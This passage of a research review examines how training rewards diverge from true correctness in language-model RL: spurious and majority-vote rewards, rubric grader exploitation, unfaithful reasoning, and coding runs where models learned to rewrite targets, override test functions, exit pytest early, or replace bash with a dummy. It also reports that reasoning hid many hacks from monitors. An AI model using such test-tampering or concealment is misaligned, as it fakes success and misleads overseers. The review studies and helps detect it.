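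Suppose the majority answer is wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems in a batch. If the resulting errors point in unrelated directions, their sum grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon B}$, as in a random walk, while the correct part of the update has a shared direction and grows like $B$. The ratio of error to signal therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{B}$, and a large enough batch makes the error negligible. If the errors share a direction, they also grow like $B$, and a larger batch doesn't reduce the ratio.

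Wilson and colleagues checked this by computing the updates that different rewards would produce from the same responses. In five models, majority answers and reference answers gave expected updates in the same direction, within measurement error. The researchers then started from correct verdicts and flipped a random 20%, which left the direction unchanged. Flipping the same share by response length, so that long correct responses lost their reward and short wrong ones gained it, reduced the cosine between the new direction and the original from 1 to 0.29. At about 31% the cosine was negative, so the update pointed partly away from correctness. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that errors a model can learn do far more damage than random ones.

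They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each kind of reward on the same problems. Within 20 steps, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.09 to 0.15 in the majority-answer run. In the other run, where they computed the majority-answer reward only for measurement, the gap stayed at 0.09 to 0.10. So a grader gap was growing well before the step at which Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse, although the two studies used different models and data.

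The run with reference answers also ended ahead on MATH500, where the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% in the other run. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that matching directions at each step do not guarantee matching results, and that the errors accumulated slightly faster than a random walk. They did not analyze longer runs, where the errors might begin to share a direction, as they would if the model gave a stock answer to every problem.

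### Accuracy that rises under random rewards

Held-out accuracy can also improve when the reward does not favor correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with rewards decided by a coin toss. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

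When a fair coin flip determines the reward, the training reward averages 0.5 throughout. A plot would show flat reward and steeply rising accuracy. This pattern is the opposite of reward hacking, and it is just as misleading about what the model learned from the reward.

Much of the gain came from Qwen2.5-Math's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, which it could not run, and those responses were more often correct than the others. Random rewards raised the share to over 90%. Shao and colleagues then rewarded any response that contained the word "python", whether or not it was correct, and accuracy improved again. The same flaw in the reward ruined the models that Egashira and colleagues trained on arithmetic. Their idea of conditional advantage can account for both results, since Qwen2.5-Math's responses containing "python" tended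 to be correct.

But a random reward favors no habit over another, so something else must favor the Python code. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's clip, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2, and a token has a probability of 0.9. Its probability can't exceed 1, so its ratio can't exceed 1.11, and the upper limit never applies. The lower limit still cuts off downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. Random pushes up and down would otherwise cancel, but the clip removes only some of the downward ones, so a common token tends to become more common. A token with a probability of 0.01 doesn't have this advantage because it can reach either limit.

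When Shao and colleagues removed the clip, runs no longer improved consistently, but got better or worse depending on the random seed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers a related explanation, in which clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy (how widely it spreads its choices) rather than teaching it anything from the reward.

A low starting score could also explain part of the gain. Shao and colleagues found that making the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that papers claiming better reasoning should at least report higher accuracy than a good prompt achieves without training. This seems right, and it applies equally to gains from correct rewards.

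Contamination is another possible explanation, since the model may have seen older test problems before reinforcement learning began. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Contamination would produce this pattern, but each contest has only 30 problems and the two may differ in difficulty.

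The effect depends heavily on the model. Random and wrong-answer rewards usually failed to improve Llama and OLMo models in these experiments, but the effect isn't unique to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training of an OLMo-2 model on prompts that asked it to solve a math problem but had random tokens in place of the problem. The best of 32 runs raised held-out accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. The results were very different when the prompts contained only the random tokens, so the instruction seems to have brought out an ability the model already had.

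The models in such runs do get more test problems right, as their accuracy curves show. But to credit the improvement to the reward, a developer needs a second run with random rewards and otherwise the same settings, and preferably a second family of models.

### Medical and science rubrics

Many medical and scientific questions have no single answer to match, so developers grade responses with rubrics. A rubric for a question about chest pain might give points for naming a dangerous cause and for advising when to seek care. A language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. These judgments are less exact than checking whether 45° equals π/4, and even experts disagree about them.

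In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a weak and a strong training grader on rubric-graded questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, once with each grader in medicine and in science, with all other settings the same. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to grade responses to 300 test questions in each field. The panel's grades did not affect the reward.

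Before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, matched it on 92% in both fields. When the weak grader was used for training, its score rose sharply while the panel's rose much less and leveled off. The two scores stayed close together when the strong grader was used.

To see what the model was learning at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training grader accepted at one checkpoint but had not accepted at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that all three panel members reject:

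$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

The sums run over all criteria for all test questions. Here $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 for a new credit and 0 otherwise, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion and 0 otherwise. A single panel member's approval keeps a credit out of the count, so the rate is probably an underestimate.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
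|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak medical run, the panel considered about two thirds of the reward the model had gained from new credits worthless. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed nearly the same rise.

The rate can rise because real learning slows down, even if errors are not arriving any faster. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that an early interval brings 61 sound new credits and 39 unsound ones, and a later interval brings 21 sound and 39 unsound. The rate rises from 39% to 65% with no change in the number of errors. The rate is best read together with the panel's own score, which had leveled off in these runs.

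Results on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, support the panel's results. The model trained with the weak grader peaked there at step 200, with a score of 0.293, and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Each of the main runs used only one random seed, so the exact steps and scores could easily change in a repeat.

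The unsound credits often went to responses that contained only one of two things a criterion required, or that covered the right topic without making the required claim. These mistakes were less strange than the braces in the math run. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but the weak grader made about seven times as many.

### A signal from the model's own probabilities

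Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric for a question, have it write ten responses, and compute how probable those responses are with and without the rubric in view. The self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

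where $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative, because the rubric makes these responses more likely. As it approaches zero, the model is writing without the rubric much as it would with the rubric in front of it.

The gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. With the weak grader, the gap peaked in the middle of training and then leveled off or reversed. Its peak was always within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward peaked at or near the final checkpoint in every run, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

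This does not contradict the proof by Moya and colleagues, which shows only that detection can't be guaranteed. The signal can work in practice if the model interprets the rubric more accurately than the training grader applies it, but there is no reason to expect it to work if the model misreads the rubric. It also can't expose a bad rubric, because the goal is defined as behavior under that rubric.

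Bad rubrics were a problem even with the strong medical grader, where the grader gap was small. Three judges who saw the rubrics preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of questions. When the same judges compared the responses without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

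About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Writing more is an obvious way to satisfy such criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the researchers note that this is a correlation. Using a second grader doesn't fix the problem if it reads the same rubric.

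### Right answers without sound reasoning

Math graders usually check only the final answer, so they can miss bad reasoning entirely. For example, if a model reasons incorrectly on 40% of multiple-choice questions and guesses at random among four options on those questions, 10% of all its responses will earn the reward despite wrong reasoning. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) treats such rewards as a central problem for training on these questions, because they reinforce the reasoning that preceded a lucky guess. Adding options makes lucky guesses less likely. GPQA-Diamond has four options per question, so the science scores above include some lucky guesses.

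A response can also reach the right answer in a way that its written reasoning does not describe. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and math tasks with exact graders and examined its reasoning before and after training.

Their first measure, causal importance, tests whether the model uses its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after the first $k$ of its $T$ tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. Then they compute

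$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probabilities differ. If the answer is as likely after three tokens of reasoning as after three hundred, CIR is near zero, and the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is enough for another model to reach the answer. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer from the reasoning, then ask GPT-4o-mini for the answer twice, once with the original question and once without it. Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the two answers agree.

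Training improved accuracy, but the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. In one task that required a series of matrix operations, the model got better at giving the final matrix while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate steps.

Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer directly, to check whether the reasoning was helping. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out reasoning finished about 5 percentage points behind the direct-answer models on average. On the other tasks, they finished 18 points ahead. The written reasoning therefore seems to have been unnecessary on tasks where both measures were low.

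Written reasoning can be sound even if the model doesn't use it to reach its answer, and neither measure tests whether each step is valid. A model that can solve a matrix puzzle without writing anything down may still be reliable. Low scores matter to anyone who reads the reasoning to check the answer or look for cheating, because the text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. The models were small and had no earlier training in long reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

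Yu and colleagues found ways to avoid the decline. On eight tasks with especially low scores, they first trained the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. After reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of under 0.1, and accuracy was also higher. Adding either measure to the reward also improved the reasoning without lowering accuracy. Because a model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, they also scored the reasoning with paraphrases of the question removed. Much of the improvement remained.

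Rewarding valid steps requires a model to judge them, which reintroduces the weaknesses of model judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained a model with rewards from a grader of reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the reward gain disappeared, so much of what the model had learned was how to word its reasoning.

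## What has the comparison shown in coding runs where the model can tamper with the tests?

In the math runs, a model could mislead its grader but couldn't alter it. A coding grader has to run the model's program, and if that program can access the tests, the model can earn full reward by changing them. Researchers have deliberately left this possible in several training environments while keeping a second grader out of the model's reach. Because they know what the loophole is, they can build the second grader without it, which is much harder for an ordinary coding task.

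### Changing the target in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown-Code, where the model can edit both the number puzzle and its test. Under reinforcement learning alone, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles.

For the two models that cheated, the true reward stopped rising at about the time the cheating began. This would happen if they cheated mostly on puzzles they would otherwise have failed. For instance, when given 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, the 3-billion-parameter model tried three sums, suggested that the problem might contain an error, and changed the target to 175, the last total it had reached. The puzzle does have a solution, 83 − 96/6 − 10. After training, the model cheated about 60% of the time, always by changing the target.

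The damage was greater in models that had been fine-tuned on examples of cheating before reinforcement learning began. Developers often fine-tune a model on a stronger model's solutions first. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test file. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and the responses they kept included fewer than 200 such examples, about 1.2% of the data.

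The fine-tuned models still almost never cheated at first. Once reinforcement learning started, several more of them learned to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to cheat without the fine-tuning, cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation, so no more than about 4% of their responses can be correct. Their true reward fell while the training reward climbed.

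Khalifa and colleagues then removed the cheating examples and repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cheating stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78. The training reward was therefore higher in the run with the cheating examples, so anyone choosing between the two models by training reward would have picked the worse one.

A model may abandon correct solutions it could already write because cheating gets a higher average reward, even on puzzles the model can often solve. GRPO gives a correct solution and a successful cheat the same reward, but trying to solve a puzzle sometimes fails, while rewriting the test almost always works.

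Some models were less susceptible than others. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after the contaminated fine-tuning, and cheating rates for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. In a separate test on three small models, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. The models started cheating earlier when that share was higher. With the 5% share, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate leveled off at about 19%, compared with 60% without fine-tuning, presumably because the other 95% of the examples had taught it to solve the puzzles.

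The measured cheating rate also depended on sampling. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most probable token and 85.0% of the time at temperature 1.

Training on these puzzles also affected how the models wrote ordinary short programs. On HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests, a monitoring model classified 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing programs as cheats before this training and 41% afterward. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% to 38%. One problem required a program to find the largest number below $n$ that divides $n$ evenly, but the visible tests used only 3 and 7. The trained model wrote a program that always returned 1. The monitor's agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so the increase is more reliable than the exact percentages.

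### Responses that supply their own tests

In December 2025, researchers released a similar environment built from medium and hard problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the model's response defines a function with that name, the grader runs it instead of the real one. The model isn't told that this is possible.

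The researchers also ran every solution against the full set of real tests. They counted a response as reward hacking if it passed its own version of the tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, Qwen3-4B tried to replace the function in only 0.09% of its responses, or roughly once every four training steps at 256 responses per step. This was enough for the model to discover the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps in every run the researchers observed. By the end of training, at step 200, it was cheating on 79% of evaluation problems. The rate stayed near zero in control runs without the loophole.

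The real tests also showed that in another 14% of cases, the model replaced the function but still solved the problem correctly. A search for replaced functions would have counted these cases as cheating too, putting the rate at 93%.

In some runs, these correct solutions became rarer toward the end as outright cheating increased. Once a response supplies tests that always pass, the quality of the solution no longer affects the reward, so training does nothing to preserve it. The reward could stay at its maximum while the correct solutions disappeared.

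Some of the replacement tests did nothing, some printed results without checking them, and some contained wrong expected answers that matched the model's own output. Others checked only the simple examples from the problem statement, much as a careless but honest programmer might.

The cheating rate seems to depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. It was only about 21% when the researchers explained in the prompt that run_tests() checks assertions and raises an error if one fails. They ran this version once, and results elsewhere in their study varied considerably between runs. Still, the lower rate suggests that the 79% figure is specific to one prompt as well as to one loophole.

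Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, trained two other small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, in the same environment. Both often replaced the tests from the first step, but this earned little reward because the new tests contained real checks that the models' own solutions failed. After about 10 steps, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they began replacing the tests with functions that only printed a message such as "All tests passed", and this became their main approach. Wu and Tang saw this pattern in all five runs of each model.

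The model made many attempts to tamper in the first 10 steps, when they earned almost no reward, and then fewer just before the cheating began to succeed. Counting attempts would therefore have given false reassurance. Comparing the reward with the real test results avoids this problem because only successful attempts affect the comparison.

Wu and Tang also trained both models with the tests protected. The table gives the percentage of problems each model then solved when it could not alter the tests. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short Python problems.

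| Model and training | LeetCode | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, protected tests | 15.2 | 68.2 | 52.4 |
| Phi-4-mini, replaceable tests | 1.2 | 57.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, protected tests | 6.8 | 48.7 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, replaceable tests | 1.9 | 43.2 | 40.2 |

Training with the loophole lowered Phi-4-mini's LeetCode score by more than nine tenths but its HumanEval score by only about a sixth. Much of the damage can therefore go undetected on a held-out benchmark that differs from the training task. Because the comparison is with another trained model, these differences include both ability the models lost and ability they never gained. Some failures may also come from responses that mostly replaced the tests and did little to solve the problem.

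### Cheating when correct solutions are scarce

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to cheating because they solved too few problems to earn much reward honestly. They tested this by replacing the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini kept solving problems and never returned to cheating. Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and still returned to cheating.

A second test capped the number of correct responses that could influence each update, at values from 50 down to 10. Cheating took over sooner with lower caps in both models. This is stronger evidence than the result from changing the difficulty because the problems stayed the same.

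One explanation is that GRPO's scoring reinforces cheating most strongly on problems the model can't solve. If a cheat is the only accepted response in a group of 16, its advantage is +3.87. If 11 correct solutions are also accepted, the cheat and each correct solution get an advantage of only +0.58.

Making the training problems harder could therefore widen the grader gap even if the grader and its loophole stay the same. Developers routinely make problems harder as a model improves, so a low rate of cheating early in a run may rise later.

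### Leaky and strict graders on the same programs

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, paired a leaky training grader with a strict independent one. They used 1,461 hard contest problems for training and held out 163 more. The leaky grader runs pytest, a standard Python testing tool, in a folder that also contains the model's files. A program can fool it in three ways:

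- It can end the test process early with a code that signals success.
- It can return a special object that Python treats as equal to any expected answer.
- It can add a configuration file that makes pytest report failed tests as passed.

The strict grader loads the program in a separate process, calls the required function on the same test inputs and compares the outputs as text. If the program ends early, there is no output to compare. The special object doesn't match the expected text, and the configuration file is never loaded because the grader doesn't use pytest.

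Hu and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for 500 steps. In one set of runs, the prompt described all three tricks. The pass rate under the leaky grader rose in all four models, while the rate under the strict one stayed near zero. Five versions of the prompt ranged from asking the model to cheat to saying that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat. Prompts that prohibited cheating delayed it and reduced it somewhat, but no version prevented it.

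Both pass rates come from the responses sampled during training, so they differ only in how those responses were graded. These runs are good evidence that reward can rise without any progress. But the strict rate started so low that it had almost no room to fall, so the runs provide little evidence about whether cheating displaces an ability the model already had. Countdown-Code provides better evidence on that question.

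Before the second set of runs, Hu and colleagues trained the models on about 47,000 synthetic documents that explained the tricks and described them as misaligned behavior. The prompt in these runs did not mention cheating. The leaky pass rate again rose above the strict one in all four models, and the three tricks accounted for most of the difference. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test process early, while the larger of two Qwen models mostly used the configuration file.

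The Qwen models also passed some problems under the strict grader, but mainly by hard-coding the answers to test cases. The strict grader accepts these programs because it uses the same test inputs as the leaky one. The strict curve therefore also overstated how many problems the Qwen models had solved, and detecting the hard-coded programs would have required new inputs.

Hu and colleagues count a response as a confirmed hack only if it contains a known trick, passes the leaky grader and fails the strict one, because neither a trick in the code nor a disagreement between the graders proves cheating on its own. In a later experiment, they inspected 400 responses that met this definition, and all were hacks. The check shows false alarms are rare, but it doesn't measure how many hacks the definition misses.

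In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the training grader has the same three loopholes and also lacks some of the tests the independent grader runs, so ordinary bugs can add to the gap.

Reading the models' reasoning would have been a poor substitute for the strict grader. In the runs with synthetic documents, another model judged whether the written reasoning revealed each confirmed hack. The reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the Qwen models' hacks and nearly 100% of Llama's and Gemma's.

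### Models that hardly learned to cheat

Models often don't learn to cheat just because the grader has loopholes. Hu and colleagues also trained models without the synthetic documents or any description of the tricks. These models rarely passed even the grader with loopholes, so they had learned neither to solve the problems nor to cheat.

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a more extensive failure. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. Each kind has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader provides the comparison. The problem descriptions contain hints, disguised as specifications or error messages, that could in principle let a model work out the loophole.

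The group tried many variations of reinforcement learning, mainly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models were very slow to learn to cheat, or never learned, unless the prompt explicitly asked for it. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Much of that small gap came from honest attempts with bugs that the flawed graders' tests didn't catch.

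This result differs from the LeetCode runs, where a smaller Qwen3 model cheated every time. One likely reason is that a single trick worked on every LeetCode problem, so each success made the model more likely to cheat on the others. With 26 kinds of loophole, a trick that works on one problem often fails on the next. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that models doing arithmetic stopped exploiting a flaw that applied only half the time.

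EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models are also less inclined to carry cheating over to new problems. The group fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 of 26 kinds of loophole and tested them on the rest. Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the new loopholes when asked to cheat. Without being asked, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25%, while Qwen3-32B exploited less than 5%.

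But GPT-OSS is not always more likely to cheat. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained two GPT-OSS models and two Olmo models on contest problems with similar loopholes. When the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most of the settings tested. When the models knew about the tricks only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did in either run.

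Whether a model cheats seems to depend on the model, how it learned about the loophole, and how widely the trick works. If a model doesn't cheat in one environment, that is weak evidence that it won't cheat in another.

### What carries over to ordinary training

The high rates in these experiments are not reliable estimates for ordinary runs, because the prompts make tampering easier. The Countdown-Code prompt includes the test file, tells the model to return edited versions of that file and the solution file, and states that only a passing test earns reward. The LeetCode prompt names the function that the model has to replace. Most developers would try not to give a model this much help, although real coding tasks often name test functions or let an agent edit test files.

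The models were also small, and some worked under tight limits. Qwen3-4B, for example, had its reasoning mode turned off and could write no more than 1,536 tokens on medium and hard problems. A more capable model would solve more problems honestly, which should reduce the incentive to cheat, but it may also find loopholes that a small model would miss.

A 2026 experiment with larger models points to the second possibility. Researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments with loopholes. Both models learned to cheat without being given descriptions of the loopholes in prompts or synthetic documents. However, the researchers introduced the environments in an order meant to encourage exploration, and Kimi never found a way to cheat in one of them.

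One environment had many tests that the researchers thought the model could not overwrite or get around with special cases. GPT-OSS instead used a loophole they had not planned, replacing bash, the program that runs system commands, with a dummy that always reported success. A separate grader on the same machine might have failed in the same way.

*LEGO-RL* (2026) offers evidence closer to ordinary practice, from the development of a working system for training coding agents. Before the developers added defenses, agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the project's version history, which can contain the real fix, in 4.6% to 20.5%. In another 1.9%, they downloaded the reference fix. AI companies have also reported tampering in their own training environments.

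In 2.5% of cases in *LEGO-RL*, the grader itself applied the reference fix, so the reward no longer depended on the agent's work. The tampering rates also don't measure the grader gap, because an agent that edits a test or reads the version history may still have fixed the bug. Measuring the gap would require running each agent's final code against protected tests.

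## What has the comparison shown in coding runs where the tests are only incomplete?

A model that can't change its tests can still earn reward with a wrong program if the tests miss the mistake. Rajan's audit showed that wrong patches can pass the tests on many tasks, but it didn't show how training on such tests affects a model. Chuyifei Zhang tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*.

### Two sets of runs that differ only in their tests

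Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 problems from MBPP. In one set of runs, a program earned reward by passing the original tests, about 3 per problem. In the other, it instead had to pass the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per problem. For most problems, the two suites have no test in common. Both sets used the same problems and the same five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps.

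Zhang preregistered the experiment's main questions and analyses before collecting the data. The first question was whether training on the original tests would lower held-out accuracy by at least 1.5 percentage points. Zhang measured this accuracy on 128 other MBPP problems and 164 HumanEval problems, scoring every model with extra tests.

Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests, at about 59% compared with about 50%. Held-out accuracy was 0.20 points higher with the extra tests, and the 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points. Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and the differences again stayed within the 1.5-point margin. The Llama result is less reassuring, because its upper bound exceeded that margin on the held-out MBPP problems alone.

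The bound looks less tight compared with the gains from training. The Qwen runs improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the average gain.

Nearly all the additional reward came from disputed responses, which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. They made up 8.82% of all responses in the original-test runs, or about 15% of those that earned reward. Without them, the two sets of runs have similar pass rates on the training problems too. About 50.0% of responses in the original-test runs passed both suites, and 50.4% of responses in the extra-test runs passed the extra tests.

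### A constant gap and a widening one

A constant gap between the graders raises the reward curve without changing its slope, but if the gap widens, reward can rise simply because the tests accept more wrong responses. The gap was nearly constant in Zhang's runs. Disputed responses made up 14.5% of rewarded responses in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the margin of error. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder.

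To test whether 400 steps were too few for the models to find the gaps in the tests, Zhang preregistered new 800-step runs of the two replication models, with three seeds each, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek-Coder result is fairly strong, because the analysis would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The Llama result is weak, because the analysis would have missed a rise of about four points over the whole run roughly 63% of the time.

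The reward reinforced disputed programs, which passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In 12% to 14% of the groups of eight responses where at least one passed the original tests, every response that passed them was disputed, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to disputed responses.

Zhang's explanation is that the original tests mostly selected errors the models already made. Among disputed responses, untrained models produced the same characteristic wrong outputs at least as often as the trained ones on 9 of the 11 problems examined (7 of 11 with another way of averaging). On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. A search for signs of deliberate hacking found none.

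This may also explain the contrast with the arithmetic models that Egashira and colleagues trained, which collapsed when using the word "python" was rewarded. Using that word brought reward on every problem, whereas a mistake that gets through because one MBPP problem lacks a test usually brings no reward on other problems.

### How many disputed programs were wrong

A program can fail an extra test without being wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 disputed responses from the Qwen runs under written rules and judged 47.57% to be wrong (95% interval: 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as invalid test inputs, time limits or faulty expected answers.

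One problem, for example, is to find the length of the longest run of uppercase letters. The reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers. For "Aaa", the expected answer is 0, but the right answer is 1. Zhang's estimate of the wrong share started at 68.84% and fell as the audit found more cases like this.

These faults also affect the main comparison. Zhang scored held-out accuracy with the same kind of tests that determined the reward in the second set of runs, so any shared quirks should have favored those runs. They still barely came out ahead. But a held-out problem whose tests reject every correct program can't show a difference between models.

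The table separates confirmatory results, whose analysis Zhang fixed in advance, from exploratory ones. The audit in the first two rows checked the tests before training began.

| Result | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek-Coder | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit and the disputed share in training | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Disputed share on flagged problems minus the share on others, in points | Confirmatory | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
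| Share of disputed responses that were really wrong | Exploratory | 48% | 45% | 63% |
| Held-out accuracy lost on problems with weak original tests, in points | Exploratory | 1.6 | −1.4 | Positive but uncertain |

Only the last row suggests that the original tests did harm, and the evidence is weak. Five problems account for 60% of the Qwen loss, and the DeepSeek-Coder result is in the opposite direction. Llama's 63% in the row above is the least carefully checked of the three figures, so it doesn't show that Llama was affected most. Zhang's explanation that training selected existing errors is also exploratory, whereas the 0.20-point difference and the 800-step result are confirmatory.

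### Auditing tests before training

For the audit, Zhang sampled 16 responses to each problem from the untrained model, took those that passed the original tests, and calculated what fraction of them failed the extra ones. Ranking the problems by this fraction gave a similar order to ranking them by their disputed share during training. The correlation was 0.80, or 0.79 after Zhang controlled for the problems' difficulty.

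In the Qwen runs, 45.9% of the rewarded responses to the 77 flagged problems were disputed, compared with 2.1% for the other 173. Eighteen problems produced about half of all the disputed responses. Repairing a few test suites could therefore remove much of the grader gap, although some of the extra tests would need repair too.

Sixteen samples can miss a weakness, especially if only one or two of them pass the original tests. Responses written during training later exposed weaknesses in 74 problems where the audit had found none. The method also requires a stricter grader. A developer who has 105 good tests for every problem can train on them, so the audit is more useful when the stricter grader is a person, or a model too expensive to run on every response.

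An audit can also cover wrong solutions that the model doesn't yet write. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that lists a task's requirements before seeing the hidden tests or the reference solution, then tries to write incomplete or incorrect programs that exploit gaps in the tests. Where practical, it also writes alternative solutions that fit the task description, to check whether the tests wrongly reject them. This method can find more weaknesses than ordinary sampling, but it doesn't predict which ones training will reward, and the number it finds depends on the attacker, as in Rajan's audit.

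### Visible cheating in X-Coder

Some models write programs that look like cheating even when they can't access the tests. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained coding models on synthetic contest problems. They inspected 700 responses written after reinforcement learning, four for each of 175 problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of contest problems.

Sixty responses, or 8.6%, showed a cheating pattern. Fifty-six contained hard-coded answers to sample cases, and four gave a constant or similarly empty guess. All but one failed the hidden tests. The one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm, so its hard-coded answers were unnecessary.

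The cheating therefore added almost nothing to the benchmark score. It may have added more to the training reward, which was proportional to the fraction of tests passed, so a program that handled only a few cases could receive part of it. Wu and colleagues mention that the model sometimes exploited edge cases for partial reward late in training. But they give no matching count from before reinforcement learning, so the model may already have been doing this when it couldn't solve a problem.

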